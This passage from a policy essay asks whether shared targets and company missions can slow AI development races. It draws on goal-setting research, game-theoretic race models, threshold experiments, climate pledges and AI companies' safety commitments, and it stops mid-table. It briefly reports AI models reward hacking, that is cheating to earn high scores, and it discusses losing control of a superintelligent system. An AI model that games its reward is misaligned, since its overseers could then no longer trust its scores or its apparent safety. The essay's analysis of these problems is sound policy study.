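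Specific goals also help less with complex tasks than with simple ones. When people don't yet know how to do something, a target for results can distract them from learning how, and a learning goal may work better. In AI safety, this might mean asking researchers to find three ways a monitor fails before asking them to get its failure rate below 1 per cent.

The best-known critique of goal-setting is *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 paper by Lisa Ordóñez and three other business scholars. It argues that narrow targets encourage people to ignore other aims, take excessive risks and cheat. For example, when the retailer Sears told its car-repair staff to bring in $147 of sales an hour, they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and rushed out the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash.

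Locke and Latham replied that these were selected anecdotes and that the critics had neglected a large body of controlled research. They were right that a few disasters can't show how often goals do harm. But cheating on targets is a real risk. In experiments, people who fell just short of a specific goal were more likely to lie about their results. Staff at an AI company with a target for passing safety tests might choose easier tests, or train a model until it passed without making it any safer.

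Like companies, AI models can end up pursuing a score instead of the purpose it was meant to measure. Models trained to earn high scores can learn to get them by cheating, a problem known as reward hacking. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed their reinforcement-learning environments for the summer's incidents.

### What studies of company missions found

Studies give little reason to expect much from a mission statement alone. A 2011 meta-analysis by Sebastian Desmidt and colleagues found a small positive link between mission statements and financial performance. A larger 2019 study by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues used about 500,000 survey responses from workers at American companies. It found that a strong sense of purpose did not by itself predict better financial results. Companies did better when workers reported both a strong sense of purpose and clear expectations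 from management.

These studies can't establish that missions cause success, since successful companies may find it easier to inspire their staff. They also count higher profits as success, so they can't show whether a company will accept lower profits for its mission, which is the question for AI.

In August 2019, 181 American chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, that committed their companies to serving workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had approved it. Since boards normally approve major changes of direction, Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most signatories didn't expect the statement to change much.

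Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the companies that signed had also broken environmental and labour rules more often than others in their industries. This shows that a company's willingness to sign a generous statement is a poor guide to how it behaves, though it doesn't show that signing made the companies worse.

Unlike most of these companies, AI developers have many founders and researchers who joined because of the mission, and some have left over it. A mission can therefore probably influence an AI developer more than the evidence from ordinary companies suggests. It still makes sense to look for a board decision, a clear instruction to managers and something the company gave up, because that evidence suggests a mission without these seldom changes much.

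### What would settle the question

More pauses like those of 2026 would not be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability would help outsiders tell whether a company had paused for its mission or for other motives. If a company named its conditions for stopping before a training run and then stopped when they were met, critics could not easily accuse it of inventing a reason afterwards.

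Outside evaluators could then check logs of computer use to see whether a pause had prevented planned training or only filled a normal gap between runs. They could also check internal messages to see whether managers had expected to lose money or customers by waiting. METR, which both companies asked to look into their summer incidents, already does this kind of work.

The most informative case would be a company choosing a long delay while a rival moved ahead, with no recent incident to explain the choice. A legal decision could also help, if Musk won a new trial that reached the merits or an attorney general used the 2025 conditions to block a release. An earlier test is due in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model. The company's evaluators could report whether it had met the higher standard it set itself, and whether it would have kept waiting if it had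 not.

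## How a shared target could change a race

A company that takes its mission seriously may still neglect safety if it thinks a rival with worse aims is about to overtake it. If both companies wanted AI to achieve the same thing, each would mind less if the other got there first, and both could be more careful. A shared target might therefore slow a race even if nobody can enforce it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when this would work.

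### A race between two teams

An early and influential model comes from the philosophers and researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
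- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rival. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity (e) is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A low μ means teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

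Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Both teams choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. One then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
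2. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
3. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is ε/2.

The team keeps cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. This happens when se/μ = 1/2, or s = μ/(2e). Since safety cannot exceed 1, the team chooses s = min(1, μ/(2e)). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

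For example, let μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, and suppose both teams start at a safety level of s = 0.8. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it makes the cut, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5. With an enmity of 0.5, the first cut would gain a team only 0.004, less than the 0.005 it would lose, so both teams would instead add precautions until they were completely safe. The risk of disaster is therefore 50 per cent at an enmity of 1, 33 per cent at 0.75 and zero at 0.5.

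### More teams and more information

This agrees with the paper's general result for n teams, s = μ/en, with an upper limit of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also analyze the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Enmity | Two teams, no capabilities known | Two teams, each knows its own | Two teams, both capabilities public | Five teams, no capabilities known |
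|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% | 20% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but eliminates it only when the teams know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking fewer precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. AI companies today know a lot about their own models and can test each other's products, so they are closer to the middle columns. They shouldn't expect a friendlier attitude alone to remove most of the danger.

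Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that took risks to catch up.

### What a shared target has to change

Armstrong and colleagues list "agreeing to common aims" among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But enmity is an input to their model, so the model doesn't show how an agreement would lower it.

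Enmity depends on what a team expects its rival to do after winning. A shared target therefore lowers enmity only if each team believes the other would still pursue that target when nobody could stop them. Suppose a team sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival would pursue the target and an 80 per cent chance that it would dominate everyone else. If enmity is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second, the average is 0.85. If both teams think this way and know nothing about capabilities, the risk of disaster is 41 per cent.

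Now both teams sign a declaration in favour of the target. If signing requires no sacrifice and nobody checks, a rival that wants to dominate will sign as readily as a sincere one. The signature is then no evidence of a rival's intentions, so enmity stays at 0.85 and the risk at 41 per cent. Even if one in ten of the rivals that want to dominate refused to sign, the risk would fall only to about 40 per cent.

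If inspections or penalties deterred nine in ten insincere teams from signing, a signature would raise the chance that a rival was sincere from 20 to 71 per cent. Enmity would drop to 0.46 and the risk to zero. But inspections could undo most of this gain if they also showed each team how capable the other was. The risk would then be 39 per cent, hardly lower than before anyone signed. Teams that already knew each other's capabilities would gain more, because their risk would fall from 61 to 39 per cent. Inspectors should therefore check a team's precautions and plans without revealing its progress, if possible.

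Some shared targets could not reduce hostility between rivals even if everyone sincerely held them. Two governments that both want global dominance have the same goal, but each counts the other's success as its own failure. Two companies that both want to cure cancer have more in common, yet each may still want the patent for itself. A target works best when a team would count its rival's success as its own, for example because the two had agreed to share the profits.

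### When a target becomes a finish line

A clear target can also make a race possible, because a race needs an end point. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* points out that the Space Race had an obvious one, landing people on the Moon. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) sees "no clear prize or finish line" in AI, and an article in Lawfare argues that a temporary lead in such an open-ended competition brings little reward. If this is right, naming an end point could make the competition worse, because coming second would start to look like losing.

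The danger is greatest if rivals want different things, as the United States and China seem to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts China's several AI races with an American obsession with a "race to AGI". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If a joint statement named AGI as the shared goal, Chinese officials who had not been racing toward it might conclude that they were behind.

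A vague goal offers only limited protection against racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies can also run a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead and there is no finish line. They still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

A model from the research organisation RAND shows why a nearby finish line is harder to resist than a distant one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that choose each round between careful and accelerated development, until one of them builds AGI. Call the temptation to accelerate T. It is the expected gain from a better chance of coming first, minus the expected damage from less careful development. Let G be the extra return that a country earns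 each round, before AGI arrives, if both are careful and it doesn't accelerate alone. If AGI arrives with probability h in any round, and each country sticks to one policy throughout, mutual care is stable when:

> T × h/(1 − h) < G

With T = 1 and G = 0.2, careful development is stable if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, because the left side is 0.11, which is below G. At 30 per cent, the left side is 0.43, and both countries have a reason to accelerate. If they think the damage outweighs the gain from coming first, T is negative, and the prospect of reaching AGI first gives them no reason to accelerate, however close it is. The result also depends on careful development bringing greater benefits in the meantime, which AI companies competing for customers may doubt.

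This creates a problem for anyone who wants specific goals with deadlines. "Build AGI by 2030" is much easier to check than "benefit all of humanity", but it also gives rivals a target to reach first and a reason to think they have little time.

### When a believable promise is enough

Whether trust can stop a race depends on the rivals' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only because it fears being left behind.

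The prisoner's dilemma in the table uses the numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give for the racing view. The assurance game uses the numbers from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, a country would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, because it gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Even a completely believable promise therefore wouldn't stop it from racing. In the second game, the country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. At exactly one in nine, both choices have an expected value of 10/9.

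Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the other side will cooperate
- a larger benefit when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a side that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a side that cheats
- a worse outcome when both cheat

A shared target could help with the middle three. A company loses less if the rival that beats it has the same aims, and it gains less by cheating such a rival. Askell and colleagues add that trust and incentives reinforce each other, so a small improvement can grow, but a visible loss of trust can spread in the same way. They consider a stag hunt easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that would solve the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

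*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. In its model, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. If a disaster is D times as bad as winning is good, the change happens once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + D). That threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

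This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so lower enmity cannot turn one game into the other. It does reduce how much each side must trust the other in order to pause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. A country that dislikes its rival's victory as much as it likes its own then needs to be 44 per cent sure that the rival will pause. If it regards the rival's safe victory as no worse than nobody building superintelligence, 29 per cent is enough.

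### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the assurance game to argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They accept two assumptions behind it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if both were true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

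The first danger is war. If a country's rivals can steal its research, they will keep up, and if they can't, they have a reason to attack its data centres before it builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, all of them poor. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The country might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely because the project needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

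The second danger is losing control of the system, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect to be more likely if progress is very fast. Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The third danger is that a few people who control such a system could overthrow their own government, so an American project to defend democracy might end democracy in the United States.

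These arguments make mutual restraint look better than winning, but they don't guarantee that countries will choose restraint. In one of the paper's examples, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. To change its mind, it would need evidence that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

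Katzke and Futerman doubt that a public statement could supply that evidence. They call it a relatively weak form of commitment, since a government that breaks its word risks little more than its reputation. They have more faith in verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing what either wants. Verification need not be perfect, because an assurance game requires only enough confidence that the other side will cooperate.

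Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This assumption was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The companies that say they may build superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish a dangerous training run from work on the next product. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

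### Could a moratorium serve each country's interests?

In May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a disaster would have to be before countries chose to stop racing out of self-interest. They assume that two countries each make a single choice:

- A country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, a figure based on surveys of experts. A country that pauses takes no risk but becomes slower.
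- A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity.
- A disaster costs both countries C, which can be greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues had treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity.
- Capability and technological uncertainty decide who is likely to win.

The table gives the results for evenly matched countries, calculated from the paper's formulas.

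| Situation | Both race if C is below | Trust decides if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

A shared target that lets the loser keep 30 per cent of the value therefore makes a pause possible when disaster is only about half as bad as it would otherwise need to be. In the LessWrong essay, by contrast, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect the type of game. The results differ because the essay assumes nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, while in the model of Roussel and colleagues somebody still builds it, only safely, so even a country that trusts its rival to pause must care about losing. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to an agreement on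 maximum safety than to the ban that many campaigners want.

A large lead can make cooperation harder. Suppose the loser gets nothing, uncertainty is low, C = 2, and one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy. The leader would pause because it is likely to win anyway, but its rival would race because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Evenly matched countries with the same values could agree to pause if they trusted each other.

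Roussel and colleagues also argue that C is rising in practice, or at least that people think so. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about how governments would behave in a race, since voters can fear AI while their president wants to win. Two of the seven co-authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

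The calculations are more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting a date or a policy. A real race would last for years, involve more than two countries and offer intermediate choices between stopping and racing at full speed. But another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

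### When to expect which effect

A shared target should slow a race if cutting corners could decide who wins, each side would benefit from the other's success, and each has good evidence that the other would keep to the target after winning. A joint medical programme might meet these conditions if its members had already signed over their patents and let outsiders inspect their safety work. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also have to make cheating less profitable, because each side would gain by cheating even if it trusted the other.

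The target should make little difference if rivals give up nothing by signing, if they would still fight over the profits, or if they already trust each other enough to be careful. In the two-team model without information, for example, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 changes nothing because both teams are already completely safe.

A target is likely to speed up a race if only one side can reach it, the prize for reaching it first is large, and it seems close. "Be the first to build superintelligence" fits this description even if every government adopts it. A famous target may also attract new competitors, which can undo the benefit of friendlier relations. In the no-information version of the model, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If a shared target cut enmity from 0.75 to 0.5 but drew in a third team, the risk of disaster would still be 33 per cent.

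## What experiments and past pledges show about shared targets

The race models predict what rivals with a shared target would do if they all weighed gains and losses correctly, but real people may behave differently. Since 2008, researchers have tested how people behave by giving small groups real money and a common target. If a group misses the target, its members risk losing the money.

### A target that everyone knows

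In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, players paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected at least €120, half of its money, its members kept what they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it. Only one group succeeded at 50 per cent risk, and none did at 10 per cent. The target was the same in all three versions, so the difference came from the risk players faced. A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk but only €4 at the highest. A company that thinks AI poses little danger is like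 the low-risk players and has little reason to pay to reach a safety target.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, don't know exactly how much is enough. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but they were free to ignore both.

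When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. It made no difference whether they also knew the exact size of the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups failed.

Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed and pledged more than groups that knew it, but gave about half as much. When everything was known, the average group proposed 152 chips, pledged 147 and gave 151. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average group proposed 166, pledged 158 and gave 77.

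The effect of a single chip explains the gap. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of the loss by 1/R. To the player who buys it, the chip is worth:

> €15/R + €0.05

With a range of 100, a chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. The expensive chips cost €1, so players face a prisoner's dilemma in which the group gains if players buy them, but each player would rather not. When players know the threshold, the game becomes an assurance game. One missing chip can cost each of them €15, so they want to do their share if they expect the others to.

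The formula implies that cooperation should collapse once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with groups of ten. The second column of the table is calculated from the formula.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
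|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups stopped succeeding at the point the theory predicted. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so the two studies probably share those games, and the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first. All the players were students at one German university.

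An Australian experiment provides a more independent test. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 40 groups of six played a ten-round game like Milinski's, with proposals and pledges added. When groups knew the threshold was $120, nine of ten raised that much. Only three of ten did when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, seven of ten reached $120, though with so few groups that improvement could be due to chance. Only two of those ten raised the $132 that would have guaranteed that they met the threshold.

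Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when the threshold for danger is uncertain than when there is no threshold. They also describe an experiment in which adding a target halfway through the game made groups modestly more likely to reach the final one. This mildly supports Pachocki's plan to set one limit at a time, although the players knew where both thresholds were.

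### Does reviewing pledges help?

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries choose their own pledges and review one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, imitated this process with 39 groups of five students. Each group held 100 chips and was certain to suffer a loss if it contributed 50 or fewer. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. In three versions of the game, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either before contributing, halfway through or at the end. In a fourth version, nobody gave grades.

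Reviews mainly affected what people said. Groups that expected a review generally set higher targets and pledged more. Contributions rose most, by 19 per cent, when the review came at the end, but even that increase was of borderline statistical significance. It would have cut the average chance of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. One or two players who gave very little were almost enough to ruin a group's chances, partly because the others then gave less too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar limit in another experiment, where communication improved results overall but did not sway committed free riders.

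Pledges may work better if they take effect only once everyone has accepted all of them. No company would then have to slow down before its rivals had agreed to do the same. In a laboratory test, this kind of bargaining made groups more efficient in every setting, apparently because it let cooperative players test their partners without risk.

The experiments strongly support the idea that shared targets work when people know the danger line, but they barely test whether people must also see each other's contributions. In the 2012 games, players chose their contributions without seeing anyone else's, and groups with a known threshold still succeeded. In the 2016 games, everyone could see all the contributions, and most groups still did badly. None of these studies compared visible contributions with hidden ones. Visibility probably matters more when a race lasts for years and rivals have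 reasons to lie, but this is an inference from theory.

### Common goals among rivals

The players in these games were not in conflict with one another, unlike many AI companies and governments. The best-known study of common goals among rivals is the Robbers Cave experiment, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. He divided 22 boys, aged about 11, into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. After competing for prizes, the groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not make them friendlier.

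Staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. After the groups had worked together for several days, Eagles made up 36 per cent of the Rattlers' friends, up from 6 per cent, and Rattlers made up 23 per cent of the Eagles' friends, up from 8 per cent.

This fits the idea that a common goal can reduce enmity, but it is weak evidence. Sherif had no comparison camp where the boys just had more time to calm down. In her 2018 book *The Lost Boys*, the psychologist Gina Perry drew on his archives to argue that staff had encouraged the conflict. She also described a similar study that Sherif abandoned in 1953 after boys who had already made friends refused to turn on each other. Later research suggests that common goals can backfire. In 1977 Stephen Worchel and colleagues found that groups with a history of competition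 liked each other less after failing at a joint task.

Sherif's tasks also required both groups to work together. The Rattlers needed the Eagles' help to move the truck, but a company that expects to build superintelligence by itself doesn't need its rival's help.

### Which condition is frontier AI in?

Frontier AI most resembles the bottom row of the table. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before its developers lose control of it. The students at least knew the range of possible thresholds and roughly what they would lose, but people who work on AI disagree about whether a threshold exists.

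In some ways, a shared target is harder to meet in AI than in the game. Generous players can make up for a selfish one by putting in more chips, but a careful lab cannot compensate for a rival that builds something uncontrollable. A player who gave nothing saved at most €11, while a company that ignores a limit might hope to dominate its industry. Contributions are also harder to see, because outsiders can examine a released model more easily than they can check how much it was tested beforehand. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and small groups agree more easily.

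Developers could solve part of the problem by agreeing on a limit on perplexity. Everyone would then know where the limit was, even if nobody knew where the real danger began. But crossing the limit would do no damage unless it happened to be set where the danger began, so the negotiators would have to add a consequence for crossing it.

In the 2012 game, a fine of €1 for each chip missing from a player's agreed share would have made every chip worth buying, wherever the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a real example, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. None of the three AI agreements from autumn 2026 includes anything similar.

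### Global goals and national governments

Outside the laboratory, a shared target can change what signatories say, what rules and budgets they adopt, and how they act, each to a different degree.

The Sustainable Development Goals are the most ambitious set of shared targets governments have adopted. In 2015, UN members agreed on 17 goals and 169 more specific targets, most of them to be met by 2030. A team of 61 scholars later assessed more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects, published between 2016 and April 2021.

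They found that the goals had mainly changed how people talked. By then, 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress at the UN, and many companies and cities had adopted the language of the goals. Changes in policy were rarer. Some governments created new offices or coordinating bodies, but there was little evidence that governments had moved substantial funding, and they tended to choose the goals that matched their existing plans. In 2019, four years after the goals were adopted, South Africa planned to get 59 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2030.

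The goals had little effect, even though they have dates and hundreds of indicators, which "AI should benefit all of humanity" lacks. Governments that miss the goals face no penalty, although campaigners did use them to hold governments to account. The assessment relied mainly on research in English and predates most of the period the goals cover.

### Did the Paris temperature goal change policy?

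The Paris Agreement set a target of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. It has probably affected policy more than the Sustainable Development Goals. Britain is a fairly clear example. In 2018 the government asked its climate advisers what the agreement implied for the country's target, and in 2019 it replaced a planned 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 with a target of net zero.

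Emissions projections have improved too. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2023 that, under the policies in place when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, emissions would have risen by 16 per cent between 2015 and 2030. By 2023 the expected rise was 3 per cent. The agreement doesn't account for all of this improvement, because solar power and batteries also became much cheaper, and governments might have used them anyway.

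As in the laboratory, countries' pledges still fall short of the target, and their actions fall short of their pledges. In 2025 the same UN agency estimated that warming would reach 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges, and 2.8°C under existing policies. Global emissions reached a record in 2024. The United States has also left the agreement twice, so even a target that almost every country accepts may not survive a change of government in one of the most important countries.

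The hopeful lesson for AI is that national advisers and campaigners could use a numerical temperature goal to work out what their own country should do. A promise of safe and beneficial AI is too vague to use in this way.

### What AI companies did after promising

AI companies have made two big sets of promises to governments. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. These included having people attack the companies' models to find weaknesses, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

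Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

Companies tended to do well where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but this doesn't fit their scores for individual companies.)

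These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this would score zero, while one that made no images or audio could get full marks for labelling them. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

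The second set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them.

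Many signatories kept the promise late or never kept it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept it by the 10 February 2025 deadline, according to a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies. The other eight signatories include all three Chinese companies named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

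In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because some of the criteria come from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

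The parts that matter most for a shared limit are among the weakest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which leaves the danger line about as uncertain as it was in the failed experiments. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, so all their standards could slip together. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

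The Seoul promises changed written policies at more than half of the companies that signed. There is much less evidence about the companies' conduct, because these assessments graded documents. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to slow work on Astra under its own framework, which is one of the few public cases in which a written threshold appears to have affected what a company built.

The law may make such cases more common. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The fines are small for companies that spend billions, and they may encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague.

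### A decisive study of AI developers

The best study would measure developers' conduct before and after they accept a shared limit, and compare it with that of similar developers that haven't accepted it yet. Simply comparing developers that accept the limit with those that don't would be misleading, because careful developers are more likely to accept it.

A lottery could solve this problem. Suppose eight developers agreed to the same limit and the same penalties, and drew lots to choose four that would start immediately and four that would start six months later. Evaluators inside all eight companies would record measures chosen in advance:

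- how many hours of safety testing each model received before release
- how often a failed test delayed a release or a training run
- how much computing power went to safety research
- whether managers overruled safety staff

If the limit had no effect, the four early starters would have a 1 in 70 chance (about 1.4 per cent) of showing the four largest improvements on a given measure, because there are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight. Even a study this small could therefore provide fairly strong evidence of a large effect.

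The hardest part would be persuading four companies to restrain themselves while four rivals did not. The late starters might also use the six months to race ahead, and comparing the early starters with them would then make the limit look more effective than it was. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the late starters' behaviour with records of how they behaved before the lottery. A shorter gap would make the study easier to accept but leave less time for differences to appear.

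The limit would have changed conduct if the early starters delayed models that failed tests and accepted the loss of customers, but if they only published better frameworks, it would have changed only written policy, as the Seoul commitments did. A second lottery could determine which companies' safety work their rivals could see. This would test the effect of visibility, which the laboratory experiments left out.

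## Technology programmes built around one clear target

No group of AI developers has agreed to a trial of that kind, so the best evidence on large targets comes from older technologies. In the twentieth century, governments organised several big research programmes around a single technical aim. Four of them left good records of who chose the target, whether that choice came before the decision to hurry, who the rival was, and what happened afterwards. These four can't establish a general rule, because they are famous cases and people remember spectacular successes and failures better than ordinary programmes. But they involved real rivals and real money, on a far larger scale than any laboratory game.

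| Programme | Who chose the target | What came first | Main rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
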